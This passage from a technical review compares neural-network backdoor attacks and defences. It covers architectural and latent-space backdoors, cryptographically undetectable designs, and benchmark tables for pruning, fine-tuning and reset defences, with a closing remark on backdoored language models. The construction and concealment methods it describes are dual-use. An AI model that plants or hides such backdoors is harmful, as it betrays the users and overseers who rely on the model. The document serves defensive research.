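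Bober-Irizar and colleagues' own design meets the first condition only loosely, since the branch joins the network before the last trainable layers. Those layers could have learned to cancel the branch's signal if they had encountered it often enough during training. Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) note in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* that the original backdoor activated only some of the time and that training could disable it. A defender who knew the trigger might therefore weaken this backdoor by training on correctly labelled images that contain the trigger, as in exact purification. Bober-Irizar and colleagues did not test this.

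### Why the attack had no target class

The attacker chooses the branch's signal but not the retrained weights that connect it to the classes. Suppose the branch adds 10 to one activation, and retraining gives that activation weights of 0.1, 0.5 and −0.2 to three classes. The trigger then changes the logits by 1, 5 and −2, which favours the second class. If another training run produced weights of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.2, the trigger would favour the first class.

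In one retrained face recogniser, the checkerboard made the network label every image as Will Smith. The attacker could not have chosen him in advance, because the architecture treats all classes alike. Bober-Irizar and colleagues explain that a targeted attack would need several triggers or different connections to different classes. The attacker would also have to know which output the user would assign to each class.

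### Later designs and attempts to spot them

Langford and colleagues overcame several of these limitations. Their detectors use fixed logic to recognise any pattern the attacker chooses, and contain no learned parameters, so retraining provably leaves them intact. The paper describes 12 types of architectural backdoor, classified by where they detect the trigger, how the signal travels and how it rejoins the network. The signal can travel along a separate branch or share the main path with the normal computation. A backdoor that shares the main path could evade the rule Bober-Irizar and colleagues had suggested, which was to reject any architecture with a direct connection from input to output.

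Besides causing wrong classifications, an architectural backdoor can let an attacker obtain information from another user's request or control its result. Providers often process several users' inputs together in a batch, and *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes backdoors that break the separation between these inputs. Standard tests of accuracy and ASR would not reveal this because they evaluate each input separately.

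The source code that a defender reviews may not contain the backdoor. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, describes attacks that add a branch when software converts or compiles the finished model. The branch is then visible only in the converted graph. Scanners have flagged suspicious branches in models on public websites, but Childress and colleagues say no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger them.

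Even when the backdoor is in the source code, people often overlook it. In a study by Langford and colleagues, developers identified the suspicious components in 37% of cases, and language models did better. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), 14 participants compared clean and backdoored code for two models that process images and text. Before hearing about the backdoors, eight preferred the backdoored version of one model and ten preferred the backdoored version of the other, but the sample is too small to show a real preference. Once they knew there might be a backdoor, one participant found it in one model, and nobody found it in the other. Several flagged harmless components instead.

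### Removing the branch from the graph

Childress and colleagues recommend looking for the malicious branch by comparing the graph with a trusted reference, or by searching for inputs that activate hidden parts of the graph. The defender then deletes the suspicious part, checks accuracy and fine-tunes the network if necessary. She then exports the model again with trusted software, since a compromised compiler could put the branch back.

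Removing a separate branch should work well if the branch outputs zero on clean images. Removing d(x) from z(x) = h(x) + d(x) leaves h(x), which is what the later layers already receive when the trigger is absent. If the branch produces a small signal on clean images, the later layers may have adapted to it, and some fine-tuning may be necessary.

There is little experimental evidence for removal. Childress and colleagues credit Bober-Irizar and colleagues' 2022 paper with a successful test, but that paper contains no such experiment. Removal is harder when the malicious operations are part of blocks that the normal task needs, because deleting them can lower accuracy. If there are several branches, the trigger may still work after the defender deletes one. Childress and colleagues advise removing branches until the attack fails, but the defender can only check whether it fails if she knows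 the trigger or has a good reconstruction of it.

A defender can avoid the search by rebuilding the network from an architecture she trusts. If the backdoor is only in the graph, she may be able to copy the trained weights into the clean architecture. If she doesn't trust the weights either, she has to train new ones.

### Backdoors that look like ordinary weights

An architectural backdoor survives a complete weight reset, but a careful defender could find its extra operations in the graph. Resetting all the weights does remove a backdoor hidden in ordinary weights, though the defender may have no way of knowing that a reset is needed.

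Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish the backdoored model from one without a backdoor. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. One of their designs adds a circuit that checks the input for a digital signature that only the attacker can produce. Someone who can only query the model cannot detect this backdoor, but anyone who inspects the weights can see the circuit.

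Another design is undetectable even to a defender who can read every weight. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, whose weights are random instead of trained. Normally, these weights vary equally in every direction. The attacker makes them vary slightly more along a secret direction ν, so that the variance along any direction u is

1 + θ (u · ν)²,

where u and ν have length 1 and θ is the strength of the change. The variance is 1 + θ along ν and 1 at right angles to it. A defender who knew ν could check for the excess directly. Without it, she would have to solve a version of sparse principal component analysis, the problem of finding a direction with few non-zero entries along which data vary unusually strongly. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can do this when the excess is small enough.

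*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to trained image classifiers. Any network that distinguishes ships from trucks must have internal directions along which their features differ, which the paper calls backdoor channels. The attacker amplifies the network's response along one of these channels, then computes a faint change to the image that moves its features in that direction. The backdoor therefore strengthens something the network has already learned and adds no unusual component.

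They conjecture, without proof, that no practical test can distinguish the amplified direction from one that training produced naturally. The conjecture applies only when a company trains the model for a customer who has no clean version to compare it with and cannot train one. It also requires a suitable strength θ, for which they cannot give a range.

In the 2022 proof, the direction is hard to find because it is random and secret. In a trained classifier, however, a defender with clean images can estimate the directions between classes, and ten classes have only 45 pairs to check. Eggen and colleagues accept that a strong defender might know both the direction and θ, so their argument relies on her not knowing how strong the direction would be in an honest network. That assumption is plausible, but it depends on the lack of clean models for comparison, and the difficulty of sparse principal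 component analysis no longer guarantees it.

Choosing the strength of the change also involves a compromise, because a stronger change makes the attack more reliable but may be easier to detect. For one pair of blood cell types, the attack success rate was 97% at the strength used in the main experiments but 24% at a tenth of that strength. Nobody has shown that a change strong enough for a reliable attack is also weak enough to be undetectable.

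### Tests of latent-space backdoors

Eggen and colleagues tested ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, using 16 combinations of network and class pair. The ASR here is the share of triggered images from one class that the network assigns to the chosen other class. They tried three defences, each limited to a 5% loss of clean accuracy: pruning, clipping the weights and adding random noise to them. The table shows five combinations and the average of all 16.

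| ASR (%) | Clean network | Backdoored network | After pruning | After weight clipping | After noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ship to truck | 33 | 93 | 93 | 92 | 85 |
| ResNet-18, erythroblast to basophil | 49 | 90 | 66 | 54 | 55 |
| ResNet-18, lymphocytes to debris | 27 | 88 | 99 | 35 | 68 |
| Transformer, lymphocyte to monocyte | 25 | 98 | 44 | 78 | 71 |
| Transformer, car to truck | 91 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 93 |
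| Average of all 16 | 53 | 93 | 88 | 82 | 83 |

The clean network already had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 53%, so removing the backdoor would only return the ASR to that level. For cars and trucks, the planted change barely affected the ASR, so the high ASR after each defence is weak evidence that a backdoor survived.

Eggen and colleagues say that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable, which is true of most combinations but not all. For the erythroblast pair, weight clipping left an ASR of 54%, within the margin of error of the clean network's 49%, and clean accuracy was still 96%. They also call the attack's effect on normal accuracy negligible, but in ResNet-18 it ranged from almost nothing to nine percentage points.

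The backdoors also survived five epochs of fine-tuning, with or without pruning first. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class with an unusually small trigger, did not reliably identify the target in any combination. SmoothInv, which reconstructs a trigger from a single image, also found effective triggers for other classes. Such false alarms would be expected if ordinary networks contain many usable channels.

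The tests did not include resetting the output layer, although the design suggests that this would remove the backdoor. Eggen and colleagues say that the finished network differs from its clean counterpart only in that layer's weights. A defender with enough clean data could therefore replace the layer and discard everything the attacker had planted. The network would still be vulnerable to the faint input changes that fool clean networks, but that weakness comes from normal training.

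### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A backdoor that provably cannot be detected may still be removable. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that enough fine-tuning always removes the backdoor, because it eventually amounts to retraining. A defender with trusted data and a trusted architecture can also discard the model and train a new one without learning whether the old one had a backdoor.

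Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, look for methods that cost less than training from scratch. They start from an old technique for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, meaning that it keeps only the last two digits, but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate 20 + 30, the user picks a random number, such as 57, and asks for three results:

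20 + 57 = 77, 30 − 57 = 73, 77 + 73 = 50 (all modulo 100).

The random number cancels out, so the answer is right if all three results are right. The chance that any of them is wrong is at most about 45%. If the user repeats the calculation with new random numbers, the correct answer will almost certainly be the most common one, and she doesn't have to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

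The same approach can work on a model if the correct outputs follow a suitable pattern. For a linear function without a constant term, the value at x equals the value at x + r minus the value at r, for any r. A defender can therefore choose r at random and calculate the output for a suspicious input x from the model's outputs at x + r and r. Goldwasser and colleagues choose the random inputs so that each looks like ordinary data, which the attacker's trigger is unlikely to affect. Averaging the model's outputs over small variations of the suspicious input would be less safe, because an attacker can corrupt the outputs for all nearby inputs.

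Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such methods remove backdoors when the correct labels are close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs, or to certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. The proofs hold however the attacker built the model, and the methods only need to query it. In principle, they would also work on an architectural backdoor, as long as the model is accurate on ordinary inputs. But labels for photographs do not follow such simple functions of the pixels, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could eventually work for real models.

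## How the methods compare under common tests

Feature Shift Tuning (FST) resets the output layer and pushes it away from its old weights. Min, Qin and colleagues, who introduced it, reported an average ASR of 0.5% on CIFAR-10 after applying it. Min, Pham and Sun measured 11.4%, and Iwahana and colleagues measured 39.9%, both while proposing rival methods. The three teams used different attacks, poisoning rates and amounts of clean data, so all three figures may be correct, but a defender still can't be sure what to expect from FST on her own network.

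### What defence papers usually test

Abad and colleagues examined how researchers evaluate defences in 183 papers published between 2018 and 2025. They took 181 of them from nine leading conferences, four on security and five on AI, and added the papers on fine-pruning and STRIP because researchers often use these methods for comparison. They read every paper and recorded its datasets, attacks, models and metrics, and what the defender needs to know or have. The collection leaves out journals and other conferences, and its coverage of 2025 is incomplete.

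Most of the papers use three datasets, one to three types of model and at most five attacks. CIFAR-10 is the most common dataset and ResNets are the most common models. About 73% of the defences use CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, while about 20% use ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Abad and colleagues give the 73% figure in their introduction, but in their conclusion they write that these defences use only the two small datasets. The two most common attacks are the patch from *BadNets* and the blended trigger, both from 2017. Few papers test attacks that leave the labels of poisoned examples correct.

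About 58% of the papers consider an attacker who knows about the defence, although the review's introduction suggests that defences "almost never" face such an attacker. Only about 5% report how long the defence takes to run.

Much of the evidence for NONE, TSBD and UNIT also comes from CIFAR-10, so an important question for all of these methods is how well their results carry over to other datasets and architectures.

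### Sixteen defences at their default settings

Abad and colleagues also ran 16 defences themselves on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. The five attacks were a patch, a blended trigger, WaNet, AdvDoor and NARCISSUS. The experiments took more than 170 days of computing time.

None of the 16 defences works mainly by pruning neurons, correcting normalisation, capping activations or applying dropout. Trap and Replace comes closest to a reset. It confines the backdoor to one part of the network during training, then replaces that part. The table compares it with four other defences on CIFAR-100: Neural Attention Distillation (NAD); I-BAU, which trains the network to ignore artificial triggers; PDB, which plants a defensive backdoor during training; and Spectral Signatures, which discards training examples with unusual features. The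 figures are averages over attacks and architectures.

| Defence | BA with no attack (%) | ASR at 0.5% poisoning (%) | ASR at 1% (%) | ASR at 5% (%) | ASR at 20% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap and Replace | 55.3 | 26.7 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 17.5 |
| NAD | 68.3 | 32.0 | 33.2 | 20.5 | 25.0 |
| I-BAU | 39.6 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.9 | 26.2 |
| PDB | 71.6 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 22.0 | 20.7 |
| Spectral Signatures | 69.1 | 41.4 | 63.5 | 79.6 | 95.3 |

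With no attack and no defence, the four architectures had an average BA of about 80%. Trap and Replace therefore lowered accuracy by about 25 points even when there was no backdoor to remove. Without a defence, ASR averaged only about 74%, because the blended trigger and WaNet often worked on fewer than half the images. Some of the low ASRs in the table are therefore partly due to weak attacks.

Spectral Signatures became less reliable as the poisoning rate rose, which the review concludes is true of defences generally, but Trap and Replace, NAD and PDB all had a lower ASR at 20% than at 0.5%. This would fit Min, Qin and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning removes a backdoor more easily when the attacker has poisoned more images. But the mix of attacks also changes with the poisoning rate. NARCISSUS, one of the hardest attacks to stop, poisons only images of the target class, and each class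 makes up 1% of CIFAR-100, so the averages at 5% and 20% presumably leave it out.

Architecture mattered too. Trap and Replace left an ASR of about 7% in DenseNet-121 but 51% in the vision transformer.

On ImageNet-1K, most of the defences failed. NAD and I-BAU lowered BA to about 2% or less. Only Metasift, which selects a clean subset of the data before training, kept both a high BA (about 71%) and an ASR below 2%. On CIFAR-100, however, Metasift reduced BA to 9–13%. Abad and colleagues used the default settings from each method's published code and acknowledge that this probably understates how well some of the methods can perform. The ImageNet-1K results therefore show that the defaults do not transfer to a larger dataset, but not whether better settings would work.

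They also repeated one experiment ten times, using a patch trigger and a poisoning rate of 0.5%. BA was stable for most defences, but ASR varied widely for more than half of them. A small difference in ASR between single runs of two methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Resets, pruning and fine-tuning on the same networks

Iwahana and colleagues tested resets more directly. They compared eight other methods with their own, which estimates the trigger-activated change and trains the network to resist it. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training data, and the defender had clean data equal to 5% of the training set.

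The next table gives their results on CIFAR-10. The averages are over six attacks, and "worst" is the highest ASR among them. Only the last row comes from a method's own developers, and all the other defences were competitors.

| Defence | Type | ResNet-18: BA / ASR (%) | Worst ASR (%) | ResNet-50: BA / ASR (%) | Worst ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.7 / 99.7 | 100 | 92.2 / 99.5 | 100 |
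| TSBD | Reset of selected weights | 79.8 / 47.4 | 93.8 | 81.3 / 27.5 | 76.1 |
| FST | Reset of output layer | 93.4 / 39.9 | 100 | 91.6 / 21.5 | 84.2 |
| Fine-pruning | Pruning, then fine-tuning | 93.5 / 19.6 | 100 | 91.4 / 13.6 | 58.9 |
| CLP | Pruning | 75.7 / 29.3 | 100 | 50.4 / 9.8 | 20.7 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Pruning | 89.9 / 49.3 | 100 | 33.8 / 25.0 | 78.1 |
| RNP | Pruning | 93.6 / 62.7 | 99.9 | 57.6 / 41.0 | 100 |
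| FT-SAM | Fine-tuning | 92.9 / 2.0 | 4.5 | 90.3 / 6.5 | 26.3 |
| SAU | Fine-tuning | 90.0 / 1.1 | 1.7 | 88.2 / 2.6 | 8.8 |
| Own method | Fine-tuning | 92.2 / 2.4 | 10.9 | 89.4 / 1.7 | 4.7 |

CLP deletes channels with unusually large weights, and RNP uses unlearning to choose what to prune. FT-SAM favours weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss. SAU trains the network to resist small input changes used in place of the trigger.

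Fine-tuning did clearly better than resetting or pruning here. TSBD's ASR averaged 47% in ResNet-18, far above the 2.2% that Lin and colleagues reported. Iwahana and colleagues replaced its second stage with ordinary fine-tuning because the original lowered accuracy too much in their tests. This change alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because when Lin and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning after the reset, the ASR was at most 7.6% for the four attacks they tried. In the test with a patch, TSBD left a BA of only 29% and an ASR of 91%, so it badly damaged the network without stopping the attack. Without that test, its average ASR would still be 39%.

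After fine-pruning, the patch still had an ASR of 100% in ResNet-18, but the defender pruned only 20% of the neurons. Liu and colleagues had to prune a far larger share before their attacks failed. A higher pruning rate might have stopped the patch, though it might also have lowered BA.

The results of pruning also depended heavily on the architecture. Adversarial Neuron Pruning kept a BA of 90% in ResNet-18 but only 34% in ResNet-50. The paper lists separate pruning thresholds for different datasets but not for different architectures, so both networks probably had the same thresholds. A defender could notice this kind of failure from the BA, but not that a patch still had an ASR of 100% after FST, because the network's accuracy on clean images was nearly unchanged.

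Even the better methods did poorly in some tests. On German traffic signs, the patch attack still succeeded 100% of the time after FT-SAM, and the average attack success rate (ASR) across attacks was 34%. TSBD's average was 75%, while SAU kept every attack at 0.4% or less.

SAU had a lower average ASR than the method Iwahana and colleagues propose, both on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and on the traffic signs. Their reporting of these results makes the comparison more credible. But they wrongly state that their method beat all the others on both accuracy (BA) and ASR with ResNet-50, where fine-pruning, FT-SAM and FST all had a higher BA.

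### When a single score hides a broken network

To rank the defences, Iwahana and colleagues combine BA and ASR in one score. The formula in the paper appears to contain a misprint, but the reported values match

score = ½ (1 + fall in ASR − fall in BA),

where both falls are fractions, and a rise counts as zero. A network with no defence scores 0.5, and a perfect defence against an attack with an ASR of 100% scores 1.

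On ResNet-50 with the patch trigger, Adversarial Neuron Pruning lowered the ASR from 100% to 4.4% and the BA from 91.5% to 15.4%. Its score is ½ (1 + 0.956 − 0.760), or about 0.60. FST kept the BA at 91% but left the ASR at 84%, and scored 0.58. Neither network would be acceptable, but the score ranks the one that barely beats guessing above the one that is still accurate on benign inputs but has a backdoor.

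### Results with very little clean data

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) contains the broadest comparison of pruning and fine-tuning. It covers 288 cases, combining eight attacks, four convolutional architectures, three datasets and poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The defender had 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class, which on CIFAR-10 meant as few as 20 images in total.

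The paper's own method, IMS, learns a pruning mask and its opposite. The main mask removes the parts that seem to serve the backdoor, and the opposite mask removes parts that serve only the normal task. Parts that serve both stay in place. The defender uses the opposite mask to generate artificial triggers, then adjusts the main mask to stop them.

Dunnett and colleagues report accuracy loss instead of BA. The loss is a ratio, and zero means no loss. Each cell below gives the median ASR followed by the median accuracy loss, both multiplied by 100. A rival team produced the figures for every method except IMS.

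| Defence | Type | 2 images per class | 10 images per class | 100 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Pruning, then fine-tuning | 29.5 / 3.2 | 6.0 / 6.2 | 12.4 / 0.4 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Pruning | 51.4 / 0.0 | 25.2 / 0.0 | 16.7 / 0.0 |
| RNP | Pruning | 71.1 / 0.0 | 80.6 / 0.0 | 80.6 / 0.0 |
| IMS (own method) | Pruning | 5.6 / 17.3 | 4.7 / 9.8 | 4.2 / 6.5 |
| FT-SAM | Fine-tuning | 4.6 / 19.0 | 4.8 / 3.6 | 3.3 / 0.0 |
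| SAU | Fine-tuning | 1.9 / 23.5 | 2.0 / 11.6 | 2.3 / 4.5 |

With two images per class, the methods that stopped most attacks also reduced the models' accuracy by roughly a fifth. More clean data mainly reduced that loss. It barely changed the median ASR of FT-SAM and SAU, much as Lin and colleagues found for TSBD.

Fine-pruning, the oldest method in the comparison, had a lower median ASR than all five later pruning methods except IMS at every budget. This is surprising because it did so badly against the patch in the tests by Iwahana and colleagues. It also removed fewer backdoors with 100 images per class than with 10, possibly because fine-tuning on more images restored some of what pruning had removed, though the paper does not test that explanation.

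IMS has the best ASR of the pruning methods, but Dunnett and colleagues understate its accuracy loss. With 100 images per class, IMS lost 6.5 and no other pruning method lost more than 1.4, yet they call the difference marginal. With 10 images per class, they report that IMS had a lower median accuracy loss than the fine-tuning methods, but it was lower only than SAU's. IMS lost 9.8 and FT-SAM lost 3.6.

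A low ASR did not always mean that the model classified triggered images correctly. The paper measures this recovery separately, as a gap that is ideally zero. With 100 images per class, SAU had a lower median ASR than FT-SAM, but its recovery gap was 37.1, compared with 15.5 for FT-SAM. The model no longer assigned many of the images to the attacker's class but still misclassified them, as with the striped pattern after BNA.

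Medians also hide the failures that matter most to a defender. With a median ASR of 4%, the ASR could still be 100% in nearly half the cases. Dunnett and colleagues acknowledge that high ASRs were more common with IMS than with FT-SAM or SAU. They found that blended, low-frequency, SIG and SSBA triggers, which all spread over the whole image, were difficult for both pruning and fine-tuning.

IMS was also adapted to a vision transformer trained on traffic signs. After IMS was applied, the median ASR was between 2% and 7% for a patch trigger but between 67% and 73% for the input-aware attack, whose trigger changes with each image. No other defences were tested on the transformer.

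Giving the TAC method more clean data can make it less effective against individual attacks. Iwahana and colleagues tested it with clean data equal to 1%, 5% and 10% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, the patch attack's ASR was 3.5% with the smallest amount, 10.9% with the next and 14.2% with the largest. On traffic signs, 1% brought the average ASR to zero, but BA fell from 94% to 70%.

### Sunglasses, tattoos and lower poisoning rates

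The previous comparisons used artificial triggers. Amula, Samavedam and colleagues also tested ordinary objects as triggers in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*. They trained face recognisers in which sunglasses, a tattoo or a mask activated the backdoor. Their defence, PGBD, calculates the average activations for each class, then fine-tunes the network while discouraging activations from moving towards the target class's average.

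The tests used a 1% poisoning rate and gave the defender clean data equal to about 5% of the training set. The CIFAR-10 figures in the table are averages over six attacks. PGBD is the only method in the table that is the team's own. MCL, which fine-tunes the network to separate clean from triggered features, normally requires the trigger.

| BA / ASR (%) | CIFAR-10 average | Worst ASR on CIFAR-10 | Sunglasses | Tattoo | Mask |
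|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.0 / 93.3 | 100 | 93.3 / 86.2 | 78.4 / 72.1 | 69.2 / 99.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93.2 / 64.6 | 99.9 | 98.3 / 74.5 | 92.3 / 31.9 | 73.1 / 21.1 |
| NAD | 89.1 / 34.5 | 99.8 | 70.4 / 40.4 | 84.6 / 18.5 | 28.1 / 0 |
| I-BAU | 84.4 / 7.4 | 18.0 | 90.5 / 82.9 | 82.9 / 23.6 | 72.7 / 59.0 |
| FT-SAM | 93.0 / 30.8 | 88.1 | 89.4 / 26.0 | 92.3 / 9.2 | 75.9 / 48.2 |
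| MCL | 84.3 / 3.2 | 8.5 | 33.3 / 38.1 | 40.4 / 2.4 | 21.1 / 9.6 |
| PGBD (own method) | 87.6 / 3.0 | 6.8 | 71.7 / 5.0 | 86.5 / 2.4 | 63.5 / 3.3 |

Results on CIFAR-10 did not reliably predict results on face images. I-BAU lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 to 7%, but the sunglasses trigger still had an ASR of 83%. PGBD stopped the attacks with all three trigger objects. Amula and colleagues say PGBD has "no discernible weakness", but it reduced benign accuracy (BA) by 22 points in the sunglasses test. On Tiny-ImageNet, PGBD reduced BA by 9 to 16 points, and the three attacks still had an ASR of 14% to 21%.

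FT-SAM is the best example of how the setting changes a result because it appears in all three comparisons. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack success rate of a Trojan trigger to 2% in tests by Iwahana and colleagues, but only to 88% in tests by Amula and colleagues. For a blended trigger, the rates were 4.5% and 50%. FT-SAM did well against patch and WaNet triggers in both sets of tests.

The lower poisoning rate, 1% instead of 10%, may explain part of the difference, and Min, Qin and colleagues had seen other fine-tuning methods fail in the same way. It cannot explain all of it, because Amula and colleagues used a rate of 10% on CIFAR-100 and FT-SAM still left both triggers at about 84%. The number of classes, the exact trigger and the training schedule may also contribute. Separating their effects would require a comparison that changes one of them at a time.

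### Methods missing from these comparisons

None of these four sets of tests includes BNP, BNA or UNIT, so they provide no outside evidence on correcting normalisation or capping activations. They also leave out NONE, ULRL, dropout (in training or at inference) and the removal of skip connections. Of the methods that reset a finished model, they cover only TSBD and FST, and both did much worse than in their original papers. That is a reason for caution about the published ASRs of the untested methods, though researchers testing a competitor's method can also make a good method look bad through their choice of settings.

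Even fewer comparisons exist for language models. Abad and colleagues experimented only on images. Existing defences mostly appear as baselines in papers that propose other methods, and their results vary as much as those for image classifiers. For example, CROW stopped most attacks in the Gemma model that Kim and colleagues used, but the triggers still worked on most prompts in their Qwen model and in the Llama model tested in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*.
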